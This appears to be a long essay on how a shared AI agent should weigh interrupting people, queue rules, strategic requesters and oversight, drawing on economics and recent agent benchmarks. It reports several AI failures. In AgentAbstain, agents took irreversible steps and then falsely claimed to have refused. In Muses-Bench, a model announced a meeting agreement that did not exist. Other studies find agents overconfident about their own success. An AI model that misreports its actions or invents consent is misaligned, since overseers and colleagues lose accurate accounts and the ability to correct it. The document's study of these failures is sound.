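**Batching** puts several questions into one interruption. Suppose that 10 of the 15 dollars come from breaking Dana's concentration and 5 from answering. Four questions asked together then cost 7.50 dollars each instead of 15. But delaying the question about the outage costs 3 dollars a minute, which cancels the saving after two and a half minutes, so the agent shouldn't hold it back. If delaying Chika's report costs only 3 dollars an hour, a question about it can wait up to two and a half hours to be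 batched with others. The 10 and 5 dollar split is hypothetical, and a team would have to measure its own.

Timing can help even with a single question. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on an e-mail before turning to their calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, so he had LookOut wait longer before offering help with those.

**A deadline with a default** limits the wait. For example, the agent writes, "I will post the short notice at 9:20 unless you tell me otherwise." This helps when silence suggests that the person is away. In the simple queue, the agent can infer nothing from silence, because after ten minutes without an answer the expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it is therefore still worthwhile when the deadline arrives.

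Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that Dana is at her desk and will answer in five minutes, and otherwise she is in a meeting for three hours. If the agent waits until she answers, the expected loss is 187.50, with 15 from the interruption and an average of 172.50 from the delay. If it waits only five minutes, the interruption still adds 15, and the delay adds at most 15. The agent then has to fall back on its own choice 30 percent of the time, at an expected loss of 300, which adds 90 on average and brings the total to at most 120. LookOut also limited how long it waited. If the user didn't respond to a question, the program withdrew after a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help.

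Because a hold favors Ben, a deadline that defaults to one is fairer when the person asked has no stake in the delay.

A referral is more worthwhile when the answer becomes a rule for later cases. At a loss of 200, the agent was right to decide a single conflict itself, since its expected loss was 30 and a referral cost 75. But if Dana's answer also settles two more conflicts of the same kind, the referral avoids a total expected loss of 90, which is more than its cost. If the rule fits only 95 percent of later cases, it saves 20 in each instead of 30, so the referral is worthwhile only if there are at least three later cases.

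This is how an agent would learn to handle the common problems in Garicano's hierarchy, and it fits Horvitz's principle that services should keep learning from their users. It also shortens the queue. If rules settle half of the five conflicts that reach Dana each hour, the average time until she settles one falls from 60 minutes to 17. But the agent may apply her answer too widely. "Wait for Ben today" could mean that Ben decides about all notices, or only that his fix looked doubtful this morning. The agent should ask Dana what her answer covers and when it expires, which makes the question slightly longer but spares her some later ones.

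### When the agent misjudges its own chances

This arithmetic depends on $p$, which the agent may not know. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on image classification, made the point that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities fed into it contain errors. Current agents' errors can be very large. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded at 22 percent of their tasks. With a possible loss of 200, such an agent would calculate an expected loss of 46 and decide by itself, when it should have asked a person because its real expected loss was 156.

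More information doesn't necessarily help. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences weren't always significant. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident. So an agent that has found an old message about outage notices might be too sure that the message applies to this one.

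In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was, then had the model either act on its prediction or escalate to a person. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time, and this threshold ranged from 53 percent to more than 100 percent. A model with a threshold above 100 percent would usually escalate even if told that it was certain to be right. Size and model family didn't explain the differences. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type.

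A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be close to right on average but far off for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, and the true figure was 78. But its estimates for individual groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Newer models may do better, but a team couldn't tell that from an average alone.

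Training improved the decisions considerably. After learning to write out the comparison of costs, a small model chose correctly in nearly every case, including on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic of the referral test, but it is difficult to supply a good $p$.

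*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that compares an agent's stated confidence with the task's outcome. In a simulated household environment, this reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In Ana and Ben's case, such an agent might know that outage notices are difficult without knowing whether this morning's decision was a mistake.

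A well-calibrated estimate can still be of little use, because even a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the agent is right in 85 percent of conflicts and says "85 percent" every time, its confidence is accurate overall but doesn't show which conflicts it will get wrong. The referral test still works, but its result then depends only on the stakes. With $p$ fixed at 0.85, the agent refers whenever the loss exceeds 500.

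This suggests answering the objection by relying less on confidence and more on stakes and reversibility. Suppose asking costs 75 and the team knows only that the agent's chance of being right is between 70 and 95 percent. The agent should then decide whenever a mistake would cost less than 250 and refer whenever it would cost more than 1,500. Its exact confidence matters only between those figures. The team could send conflicts in that range to Dana until it has a record of how often the agent gets such conflicts right.

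Reversibility is easier to establish in advance than the agent's confidence, because it depends largely on the agent's tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into classes, from those that change nothing in the outside world to those that are impractical to undo. It then gives each task a reversibility ratio, which a team can calculate from the agent's tools before the task begins. A team could go through the tools once and mark the e-mail to all customers as irreversible, however confident the agent later is in its own judgement.

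Such a list only partly replaces the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including every e-mail. That would protect the team from an overconfident agent, but Dana would also have to approve a message telling Chika that her report will be an hour late. A tool's settings show whether the agent can remove a web notice, but not whether a major customer will read it first. To account for that risk, the team needs to know $L$ and $q$, which the agent may misjudge. The team can at least estimate $q$ from its records of how quickly people object, and the owner can usually say which mistakes would be serious.

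An agent also has to act on what it knows about reversibility. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognize when they shouldn't act, found cases in which an agent took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused. An agent that did this would tell Ben it had held the e-mail when every customer had already received it. This is another reason to build such a hold into the software that sends the e-mail.

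## Theory: fair rules and the discretion that remains

Many conflicts will do less harm than interrupting someone would, so under the referral test the agent settles them itself. That means choosing between colleagues, and its choice can harm one of them a lot even when the team as a whole loses little.

### Three rules for one queue

Suppose that on a quieter day three jobs need the same test machine, which can run only one at a time. Ben asked first, for six hours. Ana asked next, for one hour, and Chika asked last, for two. All three are waiting when the machine becomes free. The table gives the hour at which each job finishes and the longest time anyone waits beyond the hours their own job needs.

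| Rule | Ben | Ana | Chika | Mean | Longest extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7.3 | 7 (Chika) |
| Shortest first | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4.3 | 3 (Ben) |
| Hourly turns, in order of arrival | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.3 | 3 (Ben and Chika) |

Running the shortest job first lowers the mean time to a result by three hours compared with first come, first served. Ana and Chika each get their results six hours sooner because they no longer wait for Ben's long job, which now runs last. Ben gets his results three hours later.

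With hourly turns, Ben again finishes at hour 9, while Ana and Chika finish later than they would under shortest first, so nobody prefers turns on finishing times alone. But turns don't require an estimate of how long each job will take, which is a big advantage if the agent's estimates are poor. Ben can also look at some output after the first hour and may spot a mistake in it.

A single day's figures make shortest first look better than it is. Suppose a new one-hour job arrives every hour. Whenever the machine becomes free, a shorter job than Ben's is waiting, so his never starts, even though the agent follows the rule correctly each time. This happens only if short jobs fill all of the machine's time. If one arrived every two hours, the machine would soon have a free hour and Ben's job would start. First come, first served prevents an indefinite wait, and so does taking turns, because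 Ben's job comes round again however many others join the queue.

A team can keep most of the benefit of doing the shortest job first while also giving priority to jobs that have waited longer. For example, the agent could take half an hour off a job's nominal length for every hour it has waited. After ten hours, Ben's job would rank equally with a new one-hour job, and soon after it would go first.

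### Weights and precedence

The table treats everyone's hours alike, but an hour's delay may matter much more to one requester than to another. Suppose each hour until a job finishes has a weight of 1 for Ana and Chika and 7 for Ben. The weighted total is 42 + 7 + 9 = 58 if Ben's job runs first and 1 + 3 + 63 = 67 if it runs last. The total is lowest when the agent ranks jobs by weight divided by length, which gives 7/6 for Ben, 1 for Ana and 1/2 for Chika. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum to combine people's interests, and here it is applied to a queue.

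**Strict precedence**, the hard constraint in their formula, counts a lower-ranked request only if it does not harm a higher-ranked one. If Ben outranks Ana, his job goes first even when she loses 100 for each hour she waits. She loses 600 so that Ben can avoid losing 7 from an hour's delay.

Strict precedence would be a foolish way to run a queue, but it suits some instructions. Dana's ban on naming suppliers might protect a contract. Suppose her objection counts for 20, and thirty colleagues would each find it slightly convenient to name the hosting company, which counts for 1 each. A weighted sum lets them outvote her by 30 to 20. Under strict precedence, no number of these small conveniences would justify breaking the contract.

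The effect of strict precedence depends heavily on what counts as harm. If any delay counts, Chika's low-ranked report can't run while a higher-ranked job is waiting, and a steady flow of such jobs would leave her waiting indefinitely, as Ben was under shortest first. If the team ignores delays of up to an hour, Ana's job can go ahead of Ben's after all.

A team could rank its members once, but a weighted sum requires knowing how much harm an hour's delay will do to each job, and the team couldn't list that beforehand. The agent has to get that figure from the requester, who has a stake in the answer.

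### Why requesters exaggerate

Suppose Ben really loses 2 for each hour of delay, which puts him last. If he tells the agent 7, he goes first and finishes three hours sooner, a gain of 6. Ana and Chika each wait six hours longer and lose 12 between them. They can also enter 7, and if all three do, the order returns to shortest first and the figures no longer contain any information about urgency.

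*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. The agent tries to maximize the sum of several people's payoffs, which it doesn't know at first and has to infer from what they do. Because each person wants the best result for herself, she may gain by misleading the agent. A single user would have no reason to mislead it, because they both want the same thing.

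The researchers showed this in a small simulated world, where a robot learned what to do from two people's demonstrations. One person was always honest, but the other could quickly compute a demonstration that exaggerated his likes or dislikes to pull the robot's behavior toward what he wanted.

A cleverer procedure won't remove the incentive altogether. In social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, a procedure is straightforward if each person has a best way to act whatever the others do, so nobody gains by guessing their moves. Allan Gibbard showed in 1978 that, under fairly general conditions, a straightforward procedure must allow only two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random among procedures of those kinds.

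Limiting a choice to two outcomes doesn't always remove the incentive to misreport preferences. If Ana, Ben and Dana vote on whether to publish or wait, none of them has a reason to vote against their own preference. But if the agent asks how strongly they feel, each has a reason to exaggerate.

A fair lottery over whose wishes prevail also leaves no reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this procedure, known as random dictatorship, among others that are *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting. The drawback is that a lottery can miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give a pair of preferences that fits the outage well:

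| | Full notice now | Short notice now | No notice yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worth to Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The short notice is best for Ana and Ben together, but it is neither person's first choice, so an agent that draws lots between their first choices never publishes it. To find it, the agent has to ask about their second choices and how much they value them, and Ana and Ben could slant their answers in their own favor.

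### What keeps requests honest

People exaggerate less when exaggerating hurts them. Fickinger and colleagues consider demonstrations that themselves have consequences, as when a person teaches a robot by doing real work and lives with the results. If those consequences matter enough to her compared with what the robot does later, she does best by being honest under any procedure. In their example with three voters and three options, one third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically if she cares only about the collective result. That falls to one ninth if she cares as much about her own act as about the result.

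In the simulated world, though, the strategic person became honest only when he gave the direct consequences more than a hundred times the weight of the robot's behavior. A requester who types "urgent" faces no such consequences. The results concern demonstrations, so applying them to typed requests is an inference, but they suggest that such a claim is weak evidence that the request is urgent.

Charging people for priority would discourage them from exaggerating their urgency. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) describe payment schemes from economics that charge each person for the loss their strategic behavior causes others. If Ben goes first, Ana and Chika lose 12 between them, so he would pay 12. If he really loses 2 for each hour of delay, going first saves him only 6, so he has no reason to lie. If he loses 7 an hour, it saves him 21, which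 is worth the charge. Colleagues are unlikely to pay each other in cash, but a team could give everyone the same monthly allowance of priority credits.

The agent can also ask for facts it can check, such as "the release freezes at 17:00" or "400 customers have complained", because a claim like "this is critical" is hard to verify. Even a check that exposes only large overstatements limits how much a requester can exaggerate.

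Letting colleagues see each other's requests may help too. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than a day users taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the senders. A shared agent reads messages from work accounts, and in an open thread Ana can see what Ben claims. But a false deadline is harder to recognize than a racist message, because Ana may not know enough about Ben's work.

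### Rules or judgement

This problem is part of the case for a priority rule. Under first come, first served, Ben can't move up the queue by calling his job critical, nor can Ana by writing three times in capitals. Yang and colleagues worry that assertiveness like Ana's may sway a model. With a rule, Ana also knows at the start of the day that her result will arrive at hour 7, so she can ask Ben to swap. If the agent runs Chika's job ahead of hers, she can point out exactly what went wrong.

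Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He observed that welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that workers could consistently follow only the most basic ones. Police officers had so many laws to enforce that they had to choose which to apply. A shared agent with sixty standing instructions in its memory could be in a similar position, since several may fit one request and the agent would choose among them. The best argument in defense of rules is that there can be few of them, and that they can state which prevails when two apply.

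Judgement works better than a rule when the rule doesn't fit the case. If Ben's six-hour job is routine cleaning of old files and Ana's one-hour job is needed to end the outage, first come, first served gives an absurd result. Lipsky gives an example from American veterans' hospitals, which could treat only patients they admitted, except for those who needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Doctors bent the rule by using this exception for patients who needed treatment but not a bed, and few of the patients listed under it were ever admitted. When the system began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's new program received 148 patients in five months. Of these, 51 moved directly from the old pre-admission list, which fell from 122 patients to 73.

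People can also game rules. Under shortest first, Ben could split his six-hour job into six one-hour requests. His requests arrived before Ana's, so if arrival time breaks ties, all six run first and he finishes at hour 6, as he would under first come, first served. Under a rule based on arrival, a requester could reserve a place each morning for work that doesn't exist yet. An agent with some judgement could recognize that Ben's six requests are really one job.

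But people can game judgement as well, and colleagues are less likely to notice. In December 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule meant to racially integrate its projects and remove staff discretion over who lived where. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused them went to the bottom of the list. According to Lipsky, many employees objected, partly because they wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favored. They read the exceptions very liberally and told favored applicants how to have their cases treated as emergencies. Files went missing, some managers didn't report vacancies, and the integration plan failed.

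An advocate of judgement could say that the rigid rule in this example drove the staff to evade it, while an advocate of rules could say that the discretion left in the exceptions defeated the rule. The second reading seems closer to Lipsky's facts, because the employees used the flexibility they had to continue the bias that the rule was supposed to end. He adds that the pressure of work made proper controls impossible. Software can apply a rule to every request and keep a record, so a shared agent should be easier to control in this respect, provided that somebody reads the record.

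Competition over a machine or a budget comes up every week in much the same form, so a simple rule that takes account of how long people have waited seems better than case-by-case judgement. The agent's judgement is more useful for conflicts that nobody foresaw. If the agent departs from a rule, it should tell everyone in the queue, because an unannounced exception looks like favoritism to the people waiting.

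### Authority on paper and in practice

People can lose control of decisions even when the agent follows rules or refers requests to them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how, distinguishing *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Dana has formal authority over the status page. If she knows little about a case and approves whatever the agent proposes, the agent has real authority.

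In their model, a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one, and a superior may look into them too. If the superior learns the facts, she picks what she prefers. Otherwise she rubber-stamps the recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse. Leaving out the effort of investigating, her expected benefit is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Here $B$ is the benefit of her preferred option, $E$ is the chance that she learns the facts, and $e$ is the chance that the subordinate does. The number $\alpha$ is the share of $B$ she can expect from the subordinate's preferred option.

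Suppose the agent always has a recommendation, so $e = 1$, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If Dana looks into 30 percent of cases, she gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86 percent of the best possible benefit. If she becomes busier and looks into 10 percent, she gets 82 percent. Her share of the real decisions has fallen by two thirds, but her benefit has fallen by only four percentage points. She could easily miss the difference, even if the same requester lost most of the cases she stopped checking.

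Aghion and Tirole expect overload and urgency, among other factors, to shift real authority to a subordinate. If an agent asks Dana at 9:18 and will publish at 9:20 unless she objects, she keeps her formal right to decide but has only two minutes to use it. A deadline with a default therefore reduces waiting but gives the agent more control.

Having several superiors can increase or reduce a subordinate's discretion. The subordinate may be able to "play" them against each other, as Aghion and Tirole put it. But superiors who disagree may also veto more proposals and investigate for themselves instead of relying on one another. Ben has good reason to check a summary that favors Ana, and he can probably find an error in it more easily than Dana can.

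Their model also covers an arrangement much like act and notify, in which the subordinate goes ahead and the superior can stop the project later at some cost. The superior does so only when the loss is larger than that cost. Suppose undoing a step costs 100, and Chika loses 60 each time the agent wrongly puts her report behind another job. Reversing any one of these decisions is not worthwhile, but after twenty of them she has lost 1,200. To catch this, the team has to review the decisions together instead of one at a time.

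Some of the theory applies poorly to software. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in overload, because a subordinate who expects to get his way puts more effort into finding good projects. An agent needs no such encouragement, so a team that overloads Dana loses control without gaining extra effort. Their subordinate also has private motives, such as his career, but the formula requires only that the recommendation sometimes differs from what Dana would have chosen. That can happen because the agent misunderstands the team's priorities.

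### Small choices that become policy

Lipsky argues that the small discretionary decisions of the workers he studied effectively added up to policy, though no one had adopted it. These workers had too many clients, too few resources and unclear goals, so they developed routines to get through the work, and those routines determined who received what.

If an agent tends to do quick requests first, the team has a shortest-first policy that nobody voted for. Ben, whose jobs are usually long, would be affected first and might think the agent was just slow. Intake rules can also favor some colleagues without anyone having decided that they should. Lipsky points out that agencies limit demand by imposing burdens on clients, such as waiting, paperwork and lost wages. If the agent requires a full written specification before it queues a job, people who write quickly get served sooner, and some colleagues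 may stop asking.

The comparison has limits, because part of Lipsky's account concerns strain and workers' need to think well of themselves. Discretion can also shrink. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which revisits Lipsky's argument with examples from teaching and social work, finds that professionals have much less power to make their own rules than they had before reforms increased managers' control. A team has more direct control over an agent than a ministry has over teachers, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon, but it will only correct habits it has noticed.

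### What a referral leaves to the agent

When an agent refers a conflict to people, they make the decision and know that they are making it. But the agent still makes several choices before anyone sees a question, so referral does not remove all hidden discretion.

The agent first decides whether there is a conflict. If it reads Ben's "wait until I've checked" as a remark about the software release and not about the notice, it publishes the notice and refers nothing. Competition for the agent's time is even easier to miss, because a request that is left waiting doesn't contradict any other. An agent could therefore follow an instruction to refer every conflict it recognizes and still settle most conflicts without telling anyone.

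The agent also decides whom to ask. Ana and Ben may agree on a brief notice, Dana may prefer to say nothing yet, and the head of support would probably side with Ana. When it isn't clear who owns a matter, the agent's choice of whom to ask can largely determine the answer, even if the agent doesn't intend to favor anyone.

The agent's wording and the options it offers also affect the answer it gets. "Customers have been locked out for twenty minutes. Shall I tell them?" invites a different answer from "Ben hasn't checked the fix. Shall I publish anyway?", though both are accurate. If the agent offers only a full notice or none, which each score 0.6 in the example above, it leaves out the short notice, which scores 0.8.

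Even the order of the questions can settle the matter. Suppose Dana lets the three of them vote, with these preferences:

- Ana prefers a full notice, then a short one, then none.
- Ben prefers none, but if there must be a notice he wants a full one, because a vague one brings more questions.
- Dana prefers a short notice, then none, then a full one.

A majority prefers the full notice to the short one, a majority prefers the short one to none, and a majority prefers none to the full one. If the agent first asks colleagues to choose between full and short, and then puts the winner against no notice, no notice wins. If it starts with short against none, the full notice wins. If it starts with full against none, the short notice wins. The agent determines the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, perhaps just by listing the options alphabetically, even though everyone votes honestly and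 sees every question.

A team can narrow these choices. The agent can pass on both requests in the requesters' own words, let either requester add an option, and keep a list of who decides what. None of this helps when the agent fails to recognize a conflict. People will find those cases only if someone reads a sample of the decisions the agent didn't refer. If 8 percent of those decisions are wrong and Dana checks five a month, she has about a 34 percent chance of finding a mistake in the first month and about a 71 percent chance within three. This takes her much less time than answering every question, but it works only if the agent's records show what it chose between.

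### A voice, consistency and an appeal

If some discretion always remains, fairness depends partly on how the agent uses it. Until the 1970s, psychologists who studied fairness mostly asked how people judge what they receive. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker then studied people in legal disputes, who judged the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. As *Organizational Justice* summarizes their 1975 theory, disputants consider a procedure fair when they have *process control*, meaning they can present their case to try to influence the decision, even if someone else makes it.

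For Ana and Ben, process control means learning of the conflict and getting a chance to answer each other before the agent or Dana decides. Sending a request isn't enough, because Ana sent hers before she knew that Ben disagreed. An agent that chooses between their requests silently doesn't give them process control, however carefully it weighs the requests. A team can exercise process control earlier by discussing a priority rule before adopting it, though a colleague who joins later will have had no say.

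Leventhal extended the idea from courtrooms to the allocation of resources, which is closer to the case of the test machine. The criteria in Leventhal (1980), *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, and related work of that year include consistency, the suppression of bias, accurate information, ethical conduct and correctability, meaning that people can get a bad decision changed. Consistency is the easiest of these for a simple rule to meet, but it isn't enough by itself. A shortest-first rule treats all six-hour jobs alike and still leaves Ben waiting every week.

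Giving colleagues a voice can also make the agent's decisions less consistent. If what people say can change the result, a more persuasive colleague may win where a quieter one with the same need would lose, and people may exaggerate. The agent can reduce the problem by asking both sides the same questions and requesting facts it can check. Ana then says how many customers are affected and Ben says how long his check will take, and neither gains much from sounding more alarmed.

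Chika can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about, so the agent should tell the person who loses what it decided, why, and who can change the decision. The appeal should go to someone who can see the original requests. If Dana sees only the agent's summary, any slant in it carries over to the appeal. Appeals also take Dana's time, so the team may want to reserve them for larger losses and review the small ones together once a month, when a pattern of losses falling on Chika would be easier to see.

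LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure*, argue that in a democracy one can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how the participants perceive them. Colleagues may not judge an agent by the standards they apply to a court or a manager, and only experiments with people can establish whether they do. But an appeal is useful even if it makes nobody feel better. If the machine ran Ben's routine cleaning before Ana's outage job, an appeal can't give her back the six hours, but it can get the team to add an exception for outages before the next one.

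## Tests of models: applying a priority rule and reporting a conflict

A team that has agreed on a priority rule still depends on the agent's model to apply it. The model must track who sent each request, identify which requests conflict, and determine which one has priority. If it carries out the wrong one, or carries out the right one without telling anybody, the choice of rule makes little difference. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly with simulated people.

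### Choosing the higher-ranked request

Yang and colleagues built a test called Muses-Bench and ran 26 models on it. Each simulated employee has a job, a temperament and an authority level (1 for an intern, 6 for a manager, 9 or 10 for a chief executive). In the instruction task, the model receives everyone's requests at once, each labelled with its sender. In one scenario, the chief executive wants a development project halted and an announcement drafted, while an engineer wants the project to continue and updates posted on his personal blog. When requests conflict, the one from the sender with the higher authority level always takes precedence. Requests that don't conflict with any other are all valid.

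In one version of the task, the model only lists the requests it accepts and the requests it refuses. If $A$ is the set it accepts and $V$ the set of valid requests that it should have accepted, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

Suppose four requests are valid, and the model accepts three, of which two are valid. It scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. The score falls if the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it could have accepted. But a model can score well by accepting every request. If there were six requests in total, a model that accepted all six would score 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8. Only a score close to 1 is strong evidence that a model applies the rule well.

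Some models came close to the maximum score of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. Newer models weren't consistently better, though. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, but its successor, GPT-5.2, scored only 57.1 because it accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have accepted. GPT-5.2 found the complete correct set of requests in 11 percent of scenarios. A team that switches to a newer model could therefore get different decisions from the same rule.

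### Carrying it out

In the other version of the task, the model also has to do the work, and a program checks the result against simple requirements, such as a report of no more than 100 words. Nearly all models did worse when the requests conflicted:

| Model | Accuracy when requests agree | Accuracy when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 | 50 |
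| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably respect authority when requests conflict. Their follow-up experiments make that less certain, because the agreeing and conflicting requests came from different scenarios. For four models, they took the top-ranked requests from the conflicting scenarios and presented each one alone. If the conflict had caused the errors, accuracy should have recovered.

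| Model | Requests agree | Requests conflict | Change when top-ranked requests stand alone | Change with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | −7.1 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | +0.3 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | +5.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | +11.0 | +7.3 |

Without the conflict, performance recovered fully for Qwen3-30B and partly for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-5.2 did no better and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. For these last two, the requests in the conflicting scenarios were probably just harder to carry out. That may also explain some of the drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which weren't tested in the follow-up.

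The last column shows the results after the researchers added a written policy, which included a register of everyone's verified identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The policy improved Qwen3-30B's results and worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and the changes for the other two models were small enough to be chance. A team that hopes to fix a bad decision by writing clearer instructions would therefore need to test them on the model it uses.

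The researchers also tried deleting all lower-ranked requests before the model saw them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points, but Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2 points, though that drop could be chance. The researchers suggest that a deleted request can contain context the model needs. For example, Ben's message about the unchecked fix would be useful to an agent writing Ana's notice even if Ana outranked him.

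Rank in these tests usually follows job titles, whereas Dana owns the status page and may be junior to everyone else. In a variant closer to her case, the researchers gave the most junior title the highest authority and told the model that authority depends on who owns the task. An intern or other junior employee was now in charge in 294 of the 368 scenarios. Three of the four models performed almost exactly as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent. It had apparently been relying partly on titles, so a team using such a model can't be sure it will give Dana's word as much weight as the rule requires.

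In every version of the instruction task, the model can accept or refuse a request, but it can't refer the conflict to anyone, which is the option that matters most for Ana and Ben. The authority levels always determine which request takes priority, so a high score shows that a model can find the request a rule favors. It doesn't show that the model would notice when the team has no applicable rule, or when a rule applies but the stakes are high enough to justify asking Dana.

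### Several people in one conversation

Muses-Bench also has a scheduling task, which more closely resembles consulting the requesters. The agent exchanges several rounds of messages with simulated participants to find a meeting time that suits everybody who must attend. In half of the scenarios, participants reveal some of their constraints only when the agent asks.

Llama-3-70B, an older model, sometimes announced an agreement that didn't exist. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert said he couldn't attend at 10:30 on Wednesday because of critical system maintenance. The model told him it had found a time that worked for him as well, and booked the meeting for Wednesday at 10:30. If an agent did this with Ana and Ben, it would be worse than deciding silently, because each would believe the other had consented.

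Four models then repeated the task with a single organizer who spoke for everyone and answered from the participants' calendars. The people and their constraints stayed the same, but the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and on how much the participants revealed at the start. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0 to 94.4 percent when all constraints were available from the start. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from keeping track of several people.

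A team could take advantage of this by choosing one person to collect everyone's wishes and pass them to the agent, but that would only shift the work of collecting to that person. The simulated organizer also already had every calendar and had no preferences of its own, whereas Ana, speaking for the team, would lack some information and have a stake in the outcome. The success rates also depend on which model plays the participants, and they fell by 3 to 28 points when the researchers used a weaker one.

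Colleagues can also get worse service because someone else is in the conversation. In another Muses-Bench task, the agent should give confidential information only to people on a list. GPT-5.2 served authorized people correctly 60.3 percent of the time when unauthorized people were also asking, and 99.5 percent when the authorized people were alone. The other three models tested on this task also served authorized people better when they were alone, but by smaller margins. So if Ben asks for a salary figure he isn't entitled to, the agent may also refuse to give it to Chika, who is entitled to it. The two requests don't conflict, and Chika may not know why hers failed.

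### Fixing the ranking outside the model

The mixed results of written policies suggest moving part of the decision into ordinary software. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) does this with a harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and what happens to its output. Before the model produces anything, the harness records each person's authority and access, and the model cannot change this record. A planning step then marks each request to be followed, partly followed or deferred. The model writes each person's reply in a separate call, and a program checks the replies before they go out.

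In their example, a user with authority 10 wants a letter to end with "Yours sincerely", and a user with authority 4 wants it to end with "Best regards". The letter can't end with both, so the first request takes priority and the harness defers the second. A third user, also with authority 4, wants at least three bullet points. These are compatible with the closing, so the letter includes them. A cruder system that discarded all lower-ranked requests would have left out the bullet points unnecessarily.

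Although the ranking is fixed, a model still does the planning and judges which requests are compatible. This is easy when the requests concern the last line of a letter, but harder in the outage example. If Ana outranks Ben, the agent could treat his request to wait as incompatible with hers and defer it. Or it could post a short notice that promises nothing about the fix and count his request as partly followed. This judgement may therefore matter more to Ben than the ranking does.

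When the harness defers a request, it doesn't refer the question to anyone. The lower-ranked person gets a short reply that acknowledges the request and gives way to people with higher priority, but the model's instructions forbid it to mention any other user. Some discretion therefore stays hidden, even though the system is designed to make authority explicit. Ben would learn that he had lost, but not that Ana had won or what she had asked for, so he would find it hard to object.

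On the conflicting requests in Muses-Bench, the harness improved accuracy for all four models that Fan and colleagues tested:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 | 97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31 | 78 |

The weakest models gained the most. Part of the gain comes from the final check, which tests each reply for mechanical requirements such as length or a required phrase and has the model revise any reply that fails. This step added 3 to 6.5 points, about half of the gain for the DeepSeek and Qwen models but a small part of it for the other two. The benchmark scores replies with the same kind of test, but a team would have no comparable program for checking whether an outage notice was a good idea.

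These scores count only the top-ranked users. Fan and colleagues also report an average over all users, which rises slightly with the harness, and they take the rise as a sign that lower-ranked users get more of what they asked for. But for every model, that average is 17.9 to 18.7 percent of the top-ranked users' accuracy, as one would expect if everyone else counted as zero. The results therefore give no good evidence about how well the harness works for lower-ranked users.

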